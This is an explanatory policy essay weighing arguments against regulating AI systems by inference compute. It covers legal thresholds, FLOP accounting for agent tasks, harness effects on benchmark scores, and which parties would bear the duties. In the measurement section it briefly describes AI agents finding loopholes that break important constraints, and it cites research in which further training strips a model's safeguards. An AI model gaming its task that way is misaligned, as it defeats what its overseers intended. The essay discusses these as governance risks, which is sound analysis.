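# Arguments against regulating AI systems by inference compute

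## What a threshold on inference compute would count

Regulation by inference compute would single out AI systems by how much computation they use when they run, and not only by how much was used to train them. Existing laws in the European Union, California and New York identify the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Since about 2024, however, developers have also made models more capable by letting them compute for longer on each question, and some researchers have concluded that rules based only on training compute will miss dangerous systems.

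Opponents object that run-time computation is hard to measure and a poor sign of danger, that the duties would fall on people who only use models, that someone would have to monitor that use, and that most very heavy users are doing nothing wrong. They also make a strategic argument that capability gained at run time may spread less easily than capability stored in a file, which would leave the existing thresholds more effective than their critics suppose. The strength of these objections depends on what the law would count, and there are at least five candidates.

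### Training and inference

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to predict text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words. During training, the developer runs a large amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. The total arithmetic this takes is the model's training compute. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and anyone who has them can run the model to generate answers to questions. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model.

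Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition. The speed of a chip or data centre is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, performs 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Some proposals limit the amount of computation and others limit the speed, and the two kinds of limit are easy to confuse because their figures look alike.

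Running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, since every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a fuller expression for one pass through the model:

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2 × (number of layers) × (attention width) × (context length)

Here N is the number of parameters. The second term is the compute used to relate each new token to the text before it, so it grows with the length of that text. For short texts, the 2N term makes up most of the total. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N is the number of active parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because updating the parameters requires a backward pass that uses roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass.

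A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token when it runs. The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, which this model would reach after training on about 17 trillion tokens of text. Running it would use the same amount of compute only after 50 trillion tokens.

Inference scaling means raising a model's performance by using more computation on each task, without changing the model's weights. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the sequential form, the model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In the parallel form, it produces many independent answers, and a vote or a scoring program picks one. Some methods combine the two by branching and refining.

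### What the law counts now

A training threshold is an amount of training compute that triggers legal duties. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, when amendments took effect, and it contains no figure for inference compute. The amendments postponed duties for other kinds of AI system but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, did not change those for general-purpose models.

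California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and neither has a threshold for inference. SB 53 combines its compute threshold with a test of the company's revenue, as Ord (2025) notes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked, used the same compute figure. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared that order with the EU Act and the UK's non-statutory code of practice and found that none of the three addresses inference.

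The EU does count some inference. Recital 111 of the Act, which explains what goes into the count, covers work meant to improve a model "prior to deployment" and lists synthetic data generation as an example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's 2025 guidelines do the same. Synthetic data are texts that one model produces for training another, and producing them is inference. If a developer has the 100-billion-parameter model write a trillion tokens of practice problems for its successor, 2 × 10^23 FLOP are added to the successor's total. The same compute is not added to any model's total when the trillion tokens are written for paying customers.

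The Commission can also classify a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, and can amend the threshold by delegated act, both without new legislation. On Ord's reading, California could not switch to a capability test under SB 53 as it stands.

### The case for counting inference

The same weights can perform very differently depending on how much computation is used to run them. A clear example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from DeepMind that combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. Ord cites Elo ratings of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 for the network alone, where the best human players are rated in the low 3,000s. The extra computation at inference raised the program from professional level to far above any human, with no change to the weights. Go is a favourable case because a program can simulate the game perfectly and check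 who has won. Ord expects language models, too, to gain most on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.

This lets a model stay below a training threshold while performing like one above it. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. Every threshold in the three laws falls between those two figures. Ansari gives a similar example, in which a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in a single pass needs only 10^24 with repeated sampling and longer reasoning. Both examples are hypothetical and assume an exchange rate, meaning an amount of extra inference that gives the same gain as a given increase in training. But the multiples are realistic. Ord points out that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, could use some 10,000 times as much compute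 as o1-mini, the company's smallest.

Caparelli Piochi's 2026 conference poster, *The Inference Gap*, gives the real example of DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights anyone can download and run. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. This shows that a model well under the threshold could perform comparably to a leading commercial system of its day. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much less training compute R1 used than o1, because OpenAI has not published o1's figure. R1's performance also didn't come simply from running an old model for longer, since DeepSeek trained it further to reason at length.

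The argument is most serious when a user cares about only a few tasks. Scaling inference by a factor of 100,000 across a whole business would be ruinously expensive, but someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon can spend all their money on a handful of answers. Ord makes this point about stolen weights, but it applies equally to weights that anyone may download. Scaling inference also undermines safety testing, because results from tests at one inference budget (the most inference compute the system may use on one task) do not describe how the same model behaves at a budget a thousand times larger.

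But Ord also reports that current techniques often hit plateaus that no amount of extra compute will overcome, and that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering. He expects the most capable systems will still be those with large training runs, since they benefit from extra inference too. He does not ask for a threshold on inference. The closest he comes is a lower training threshold, of perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models that developers have specially prepared for heavy inference, and he worries that even this would blur a usefully clear line. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, also accepts that inference compute has weakened the link between training compute and capability, but still recommends using training compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

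The evidence supports the claim that a training threshold will miss some capable systems, but it does not show that an inference threshold would catch them.

### Five things the law could count

An inference threshold is a legal trigger set at an amount or rate of inference compute. The term leaves open what compute to add together, and that choice greatly changes the numbers. The illustrative figures below all assume the model with 100 billion active parameters and the 2-FLOP rule.

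| What the law adds up | Assumed use | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10,000 tokens | 2 × 10^15 |
| One long task by an AI agent | 500 calls of 100,000 tokens each | 1 × 10^19 |
| One customer's month | 1 billion tokens a day | 6 × 10^21 |
| A whole deployment's year | 1 trillion tokens a day | 7 × 10^25 |

**Compute per task** is the quantity Ord's argument is about, because it is what raises the quality of a given answer. The closest thing to a proposal is Caparelli Piochi's, which would have providers declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for a single call to the model. It requires only disclosure and sets no threshold above which anything further happens. A per-call budget also doesn't measure compute per task, because an agent, a model that works through a job in many steps using tools, may make hundreds of calls before it finishes.

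Caparelli Piochi adds that a model's total inference compute can far exceed its training compute. This is plainly true of a popular deployment but very unlikely for a single task. The agent task in the table uses 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the compute used to train a model at the EU threshold. A per-task threshold would therefore have to be many orders of magnitude lower than those in present law, and nobody seems to have proposed one in detail.

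**A customer's total over a period** is a quantity providers already meter for billing. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre describes a stricter version built into hardware. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In his description, a "governor", by default the company that sold the chips, licenses a user to perform a fixed amount of training or inference, after which the user needs new permission. He lists this among the things secure chips make possible and gives no monthly figure. Such a total gives little information about how hard the model worked on any one question, since a billion tokens a day might be one enormous search or a million short replies to shoppers.

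**A deployment's total** is the compute used to serve all of a model's users. At a trillion tokens a day, the example model would pass 10^25 FLOP in 50 days. This total tracks how widely people use a model. Heim and Koessler suggest a more direct measure of that, the number of users, which they propose combining with training compute. The nearest proposal to a threshold on the total is again from Aguirre, who would have companies report the total FLOP used in both training and operating any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. He does not propose that a deployment's accumulated use alone should bring a model under the rules.

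**The rate of computation** already has a specific proposed limit. Aguirre proposes that the countries hosting AI systems impose a hard limit on the computation going into a model's outputs, starting at 10^20 FLOP per second. By his rough conversion, 10^18 FLOP per second corresponds to about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips doing inference, so the cap would equal about 100,000 of them. It would allow the example model 500 million tokens per second.

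It is not entirely clear whose tokens count towards the cap. For a series of outputs, Aguirre defines the rate as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between outputs. He then says that for one network running steadily, this is approximately the total speed of the cluster that runs it. The two measures differ when a data centre serves many unrelated customers, because each conversation uses only a small share of the cluster. A cap on the cluster's total speed would limit the size of an ordinary cloud business, whereas a cap on the rate as defined would affect only a single connected system that computes extremely fast. Such a system is evidently the target, since Aguirre offers the cap as a guard against runaway superintelligence. Biden's order is a loose precedent for the broader reading, since it required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity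 per second and, as Heim and Koessler observe, such clusters can serve for deployment as well as training.

**Inference added to the training count** would produce a single, larger total. Aguirre also proposes this, with a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP on the total compute behind any output of a model. He counts every computation that could have changed the output: the inference itself, the training of the model, the preparation of its data, and any earlier models that supplied that data. The count goes back only to the point where a human significantly changed the input. It also covers distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of that model's capability. The original model's training compute counts toward the new model's total.

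Simply adding inference compute to training compute barely changes the total. If a model took 10^25 FLOP to train, a 10,000-token answer adds one part in five billion. Multiplying the inference by 100,000, the factor in Ord's worrying case, raises that to only one part in 50,000, though performance may improve greatly. For the sum to reflect capability, a regulator would have to convert inference into equivalent training compute before adding it. Pistillo and Villalobos have suggested a rule for this conversion.

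### Triggers and caps

A compute threshold can be a trigger or a cap. Somebody must report, test or justify a system that passes a trigger, while no system may pass a cap. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is a trigger. Aguirre's scheme has both, with reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second and prohibition from 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also has both, but only for training. It provides for monitoring from 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100 chips could complete in about a week, and a ban above 10^24 FLOP.

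Heim and Koessler defend training thresholds only as an initial filter. They argue that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so closer evaluation of the model should determine which safety measures the developer must take. They would allow precautionary measures at the threshold as long as regulators can lift them later. A harmless model caught by the filter would therefore face little more than an evaluation. A cap has no such second stage. If a drug company's search through candidate molecules reached a cap, the search would have to stop even if nothing about it was dangerous.

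The objection about legitimate heavy users therefore weighs mostly against caps. Measurement errors matter for both reporting duties and caps, but more for caps. Aguirre's reporting duty would start with quarterly good-faith estimates, and a company whose estimate is off by a factor of two may do some unnecessary paperwork. He wants caps to be as unambiguous as possible and backed by chips that need regular permission from a remote governor to keep computing. Under a cap, the same error could shut down a lawful service or let a prohibited one run. Monitoring would also differ, since a company can compile a report from records after the fact, while a cap requires control at the moment of use.

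Triggers depend on somebody to notice and report. A person who downloads an open-weight model to do harm will not report it. Only a control in the hardware would stop him, but the remote permissions in Aguirre's scheme start at clusters of about 1,000 H100s. A single A100 at full speed could do the arithmetic for the agent task in the table in roughly nine hours.

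## Why inference compute is hard to count and a weak sign of danger

Enforcing an inference threshold requires measuring how much compute a system used and deciding what the figure means. In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Osogami of IBM Research argues that both steps are difficult for advanced agents. He accepts that training thresholds miss agents whose reasoning comes mostly from inference, but gives four reasons why counting inference compute would not be enough. He would prefer to limit how many actions an agent may take without human involvement.

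### Four difficulties

Researchers have studied scaling laws, the measured relationships between compute and performance, closely for training but much less for inference. Osogami points out that researchers have measured only a few ways of using inference compute, that other ways may scale differently, and that the gains depend on the task and the model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose a theory consistent with this. Accuracy in their theory rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of percentage points, but the best strategy depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. A regulator can say roughly what performance to expect from 10^26 FLOP of training in a given year, but nobody can yet say this for 10^18 FLOP of inference.

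Several parties can also run inference in parallel. Osogami imagines organisations running the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing about each other. The agent plans by a randomised search, so each extra copy raises the chance that one of them finds the best solution, but also the chance that one finds a loophole and solves the task by breaking an important constraint. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such a loophole, the chance that at least one of a thousand independent copies finds it is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, although no copy has used more compute than before. None of the operators would cross a threshold that applied to each separately, and a law that added their compute together would make each operator responsible for what strangers do.

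It is also unclear what counts as one run. An agent may save its results, and a different agent may retrieve them later with no indication that they came from earlier inference. Similarly, an agent may look up a document that another system used a lot of computation to write.

Lastly, an agent that keeps learning can turn inference into training. In Osogami's example, an agent searches at length for a good sequence of steps, then fine-tunes its own model (trains it a little further) to produce the whole sequence at once. After that it needs very little inference to do the same job, so an inference threshold that applied while the agent was learning would no longer apply. Under the EU's rules, a developer who did all this before release would have to count the compute towards training, but the rules are much less clear about an agent that goes on learning after release.

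The shortage of scaling laws may be temporary. Strangers who happen to work on the same problem are a hard case for any rule, including Osogami's own, and he concedes that he has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. The uncertainty about what counts as a run is more serious than either of these problems because it arises in ordinary use.

### One task, counted several ways

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a large program. The numbers in this example are invented. The agent runs on the same model as before, which has 100 billion active parameters and uses 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

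The agent makes 200 calls to the model. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each call resends the history of the job along with anything new. An average call involves 50,000 tokens, of which 3,000 are new. The other 47,000 are cached, meaning the provider has stored their intermediate results and need not compute them again. The agent also starts four sub-agents, copies of the model that each do part of the job and make 100 calls of the same size. The company runs the whole procedure five times and keeps the repair that passes the most tests. All five attempts use notes about the program that a different agent wrote a month earlier, using 300 million tokens, of which 18 million were new.

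Each row of the table includes the rows above it.

| What belongs to the task | New tokens | FLOP, new tokens only | FLOP, cached tokens counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last call to the model | 3,000 | 6 × 10^14 | 1 × 10^16 |
| All the main agent's calls in the successful attempt | 600,000 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^18 |
| The four sub-agents | 1.8 million | 3.6 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^18 |
| The four discarded attempts | 9 million | 1.8 × 10^18 | 3 × 10^19 |
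| The stored notes | 27 million | 5.4 × 10^18 | 9 × 10^19 |

The largest total is 750 times the compute used in the main agent's successful attempt. The gap would be even wider if only the last call were counted, though probably nobody would do that. If the law set a trigger at 10^18 FLOP per task and ignored cached tokens, the repair would exceed it only if the discarded attempts were counted.

The treatment of cached tokens alone changes the total about 17-fold, and real agents show a similar gap. In the experiments behind *Evolving Ensemble of Agents* (2026), cached tokens made up 94.1% of the input. A run involved about 186 million tokens, but only 13 million were new, and weighting the tokens by list price gave 34 to 42 million. The count of new tokens is closer to the arithmetic the hardware performs, although a cached token still takes some computation because the model must relate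 every new token to it. But researchers have good reasons to use other counts. *FlowPlan* (2026), which tests a way of making coding agents cheaper, adds up uncached input, tokens written to the cache, tokens read from it and output, across every call the method needs.

There is a strong case for counting discarded attempts. Trying five times and keeping the best result is parallel inference scaling, and the result improves because of the extra attempts. But some failed attempts use compute without improving the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared four coding agents on faults that needed changes in several places, and found that one of them, Codex, used 32.5% more input tokens and 156% more output tokens when it failed than when it succeeded.

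The compute used to produce the stored notes is even harder to count. If twenty later jobs use the notes, the company could count a twentieth of that compute toward each job, count all of it toward the first job, or treat producing the notes as a separate task. All three methods are defensible, and I expect companies would pick whichever kept them below the threshold.

Existing definitions do not resolve this. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) defines inference compute as the compute used per request. Under that definition, the five attempts count as 3,000 separate requests of at most about 10^16 FLOP each. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a much broader approach, which counts all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. That removes the need to say where a task ends, but the total depends heavily on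 how many people use the model.

### What a training run has that a task lacks

A training run has much clearer boundaries than an agent's job. It usually has one owner, or a few partners working under contract. The developer plans the budget in advance, because the largest runs need tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars. The run produces a file of weights, to which a regulator can attach both the compute total and the legal duties. An agent's job may involve a developer, a deployer and a customer, has no fixed length, and produces only an answer or a repaired program.

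An agent's token use is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 real software faults to repair, four times each. Token use on the same fault could differ by up to 30 times, although the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. The models' predictions of their own usage were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the actual figures. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found usage more predictable. Repeating an identical specification produced a spread of only 1.34 times, and a single trial run costing eleven cents typically predicted the token use of other runs on the task to within 36%.

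Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute usable in law:

- it tracks risk
- it is easy to measure
- it is difficult to circumvent
- developers can know it before they train or deploy a model
- outsiders can verify it
- it tracks cost

Inference compute is still easy to measure if the law requires only a total. Anyone who knows a model's active parameters and the number of tokens it processed can make a fair estimate. Outsiders can partly verify the total. A compute provider can check how heavily a data centre was used, but its hardware records don't show which calls belonged to the same task, and a dishonest deployer could misreport that. Cryptographic proofs could show that a stated computation produced a given output, but Ansari places them in a category roughly five to ten years from use.

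Inference compute is much harder to predict than training compute. A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design and the amount of data, early enough to have strong security in place when training begins. A company usually learns how much compute an agent's task needed only when the task is over. It can set a maximum beforehand, which would help with a legal cap, but the agent may use far less.

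A larger problem is that inference compute thresholds are easier to circumvent than training compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who cuts training compute, while keeping the same architecture and algorithm, gets a less capable model, so there is little point in evading a training threshold that way. But the company in the example could evade a per-task inference threshold by submitting its five attempts as five tasks, and the repair would be just as good.

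Cost is the feature that depends most on whether the law counts compute per task or over a month or year. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP of training costs about $7 million, so a threshold at that level keeps most start-ups and university researchers out of scope. At the same rate, 10^18 FLOP would cost 70 cents. Inference often uses hardware less efficiently than training, but even at ten times the price, a per-task threshold of 10^18 FLOP would cover ordinary users of agents. A monthly or yearly threshold would still identify large spenders.

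That leaves risk, which Heim and Koessler consider the most important feature and perhaps the most controversial.

### Equal compute, unequal capability

Compute can track risk only if it tracks capability. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, describes a case where it did not. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a system must learn to play without instructions. Humans can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines, among other things, what the model remembers between calls.

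The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compresses long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work. ARC Prize published a score and a cost for each level of reasoning effort. The costs here are rounded to the nearest $100:

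| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

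With the same weights, Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, for about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, for about $19,000. On the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to none in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. TNW also reports that another model, Claude Opus 5, went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

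Spending was also a poor guide within each harness. The cheapest Standard run had the highest score. In the Provider Adapter, total cost fell steadily as reasoning effort rose, perhaps because more reasoning about each move meant fewer wasted moves. This inverse relationship complicates Caparelli Piochi's proposal that providers disclose the largest reasoning budget per call.

Dollars are only a proxy for FLOP, and these games have fixed rules and goals and are far from anything dangerous. But studies of ordinary programming had similar results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each fault by cost, accuracy improved modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. Kimi-K2, one of the eight models, used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 and had the lowest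 accuracy. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a completed feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses, with the model, the feature and the review process held constant. It also cites a case where removing 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to recover the lost information.

Inference scaling can still improve one model's results a great deal in a given harness, up to a plateau. Many of the coding runs that used a lot of compute did so because the agent was stuck, which is very different from someone deliberately giving a working agent more compute. But a legal threshold compares different systems, which can differ greatly in ability even when they use the same amount of compute.

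Training compute has a similar weakness, because better methods get more capability from each FLOP. Heim and Koessler reply that such improvements are gradual, so regulators have time to adjust. But Astra's two best scores were 37 points apart on a single day because of a software change that any customer could make.

### How far accounting rules could settle it

Defenders of inference thresholds can fairly reply that training compute is also hard to count. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to measure it. They would count only pre-training, the main run on a large body of data, whereas the EU Act also includes fine-tuning and synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights of a deployed model, unless a specific exclusion applies. They add that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from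 a modified version of an old one.

A narrow count can be very misleading. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for the model. By their account, V3 got much of its ability from distillation from R1, and the figure left out R1's cost.

Still, the disputes over training have usually involved smaller differences than those in the repair example. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training compute, and at no more than about 14% if one small robotics model is excluded. The share has probably grown since developers began training models at length to reason, but it would have to grow enormously to match a factor of 750.

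Providers already collect most of the raw data. Ansari examined documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026 and found that all four meter tokens for each request, with separate counts for cached tokens and for the reasoning a model does before it answers. A regulator would still need the number of active parameters to convert tokens into FLOP. Companies often keep that number secret, though they could disclose it in confidence. Some computation may not appear in the token count, such as the work of the draft model in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts the next few tokens and a larger model checks them. Ansari considered including a way to account for the draft model but dropped it after finding at most one academic source and no provider that offered it.

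Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for deciding what to count. They wrote the principles for model development, and applying them to model use is a stretch, but the repair example shows where they would help.

The count should include all the compute a project uses, even on failed branches and steps that turn out to be unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would exclude discarded branches and recomputation from training totals, but Casper and colleagues object that developers could then hide much of their work in those categories. For the repair, this principle means counting the sub-agents and all five attempts. It also suggests leaving out most of the compute attributed to cached tokens, because the hardware did not compute them again.

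The count could exclude free public resources, such as notes from somebody else's public website. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for instance within six months, so that a company could not avoid the count by publishing its own notes first.

A count of inference compute should exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, which for a deployed agent might include running a separate model that screens its outputs for dangerous content. Otherwise a company could get under the threshold by switching off the screening.

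Regulators could allow reasonable estimates of inference compute and require itemised reports that justify them. A company that uses another firm's closed model has to estimate, because it cannot know how much compute each answer takes. The reports would be a modest burden for a developer that trains a few models a year. But a company running ten thousand agent tasks a day would need software to write them, and the software would need a rule for where one task ends and the next begins.

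Regulators could set separate thresholds for cost and compute and update them regularly. A cost threshold has some appeal for inference because customers already receive an invoice. But the most expensive Astra run scored only 35.2%, and even the quarterly updates that Casper and colleagues mention would be slower than a change of harness.

Accounting rules could therefore settle how to count most of the repair example, including the sub-agents, cached tokens and discarded attempts, but they could not easily define which requests belong to the same project. The project is reasonably clear when a developer sets out to build a model. But when a company's staff use agents all day, whether two requests belong together depends on what the staff were trying to do, which the provider has no record of.

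The measurement objection is fairly weak against a law that counts a customer's compute per month, a deployment's compute per year or a cluster's speed, because such a law would not need to measure individual tasks. Adding up usage across providers would still be a problem. Unfortunately, Ord's argument depends on compute per task, which is the hardest of the five measures to count.

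## Who would carry the duties: deployers and operators of open-weight models

A training threshold clearly applies to the organisation that trained the model, but inference happens wherever somebody runs it. A legislature that adopted an inference threshold would have to choose whom to regulate from four groups. The developer trains the model. A compute provider rents out the hardware. A deployer uses the model in a product or in its own work, whether or not it trained the model. An operator runs an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own or rented chips. These roles can overlap, since OpenAI develops and deploys its own models, and a hospital that downloads a model and runs it for its doctors is both an operator and a deployer.

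Opponents object that putting the duties on anyone but the developer would burden thousands of organisations that know little about the model and can do little about its risks. This is true of some organisations that might carry the duties, but much less true of others.

### What each party knows and can change

Developers know the most about a model because they have the training data and the test results. If the model is closed, they usually also control every copy of the weights. They can test the model before anyone else uses it, train it to refuse dangerous requests and limit how much reasoning a customer can buy. They also tend to have the money for these measures, which is partly why Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, think regulators were sensible to start with them.

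But developers can't foresee everything that others will do with a model after its release. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people who work at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A new method of inference scaling brought it level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting. Developers can't test a model with methods that nobody has invented yet. Goemans and colleagues note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, which is easier to answer than what the model could do at its best.

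A developer could also answer that question for large inference budgets, but the tests would cost more. If 500 test tasks cost $1 each at an ordinary budget, running them at a thousand times that budget would cost $500,000. A company that has just spent $7 million or more on a training run above the EU threshold could afford this, but most deployers could not pay it for every model they use.

Compute providers know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. A company that rents out bare hardware normally doesn't know which model its customer is running, and it can't test or change the model, only cut the customer off. A company that hosts the model itself, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service, is much better placed because it knows which model is running, counts the tokens, and can cap the budget or screen the outputs. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from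 the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes such platforms as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates", although they could be pivotal for monitoring risk.

Reporting totals would be a small burden for a host, but finding out what each customer is trying to do would be a much larger one. Ansari points out that checks on training customers cover a few large, identifiable buyers running long jobs, whereas inference involves a huge number of small requests, many generated by programs.

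Deployers know what the model is for and who uses it. They also choose how much inference to use on a task, and this is the best argument for regulating them. CERRE argues that AI agents shift much of the relevant risk to deployment choices. But a deployer of a closed model sees only what the developer's interface returns. It can change the prompts, tools and harness but can't inspect the weights or repair the safety training.

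Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem for downstream developers, their term for anyone who modifies another organisation's model by training it further or building software around it. Such a developer may weaken a safeguard without noticing, and may be unable to fix it if they can access the model only through an interface. The study does not cover organisations that use a model as supplied, which presumably know even less about the model.

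Some risks are the deployer's responsibility. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg imagine a model that helps maintenance workers by looking up instructions in the company's own files. If the files are out of date, the workers may be in danger, and no test by the developer would reveal the problem. They therefore propose that the developer test the base model in general conditions and the customiser test the adapted model where it will be used. This is a good case for a duty on deployers, but the danger is the same whether the company asks the model one question a day or a million, so the amount of inference compute does not help identify it.

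Operators of open-weight models have more control than other deployers. They can test the model with any amount of inference compute, train it further and add their own filters. Williams and colleagues accept that someone with the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of a modification than someone working through an interface. But an operator with the weights may still lack the staff to do this work. Few hospital IT departments, for example, could test whether a model helps people make pathogens.

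The same control also lets an operator make a model more dangerous. Williams and colleagues cite research in which further training undid a model's safety training at relatively low cost and left its capabilities largely intact. In another study they cite, training on ordinary, harmless data accidentally weakened the safeguards. A duty to check the safeguards could help operators who weaken them by accident, but those who remove them on purpose are unlikely to comply.

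The cost of compliance depends on the duty. Williams and colleagues list possible duties for downstream developers, ranging from registration and record-keeping to producing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. Registration is cheap, but a safety case needs specialists. Williams and colleagues worry that if many organisations need safety cases, there may not be enough specialists, and regulators would have less time to examine each case.

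### How many organisations each choice would cover

Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, used data from the research institute Epoch AI to count around 20 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. The number of developers was probably smaller, because several companies train more than one large model, but it has grown since. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Even so, a training threshold at that level probably covers a few dozen organisations at most.

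The EU also places lighter duties on all general-purpose models, starting at about 10^23 FLOP. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch had identified at least 201 models at that level and another 126 that might reach it.

Figures for organisations that run models are much rougher. Williams and colleagues put the number of downstream developers in the thousands. Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service for using and modifying OpenAI's models, had about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 models, many of which seem to be modified versions of others.

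These figures are old and count different things. One of the 18,000 organisations might have sent ten requests a month, and one enthusiast can upload fifty models. Operators of open-weight models are even harder to count, because a download record doesn't show who later ran the model or how much. Still, the gap between dozens and tens of thousands is so large that it would remain even if the figures were far off.

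Rules are harder to enforce when they cover more organisations. A regulator that spent a month on each of 20 developers would need fewer than two full-time officials, while one that spent a single day on each of 18,000 organisations would need about 80. Williams and colleagues add that compliance costs fall hardest on small organisations, and that some of these may leave the market while others may ignore the rules because they doubt anyone will check.

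A high enough compute threshold would exempt most of these organisations. The number of users is therefore not decisive by itself, but it is a reason to set the threshold higher, which would leave out more systems.

### The EU's rule for modified models

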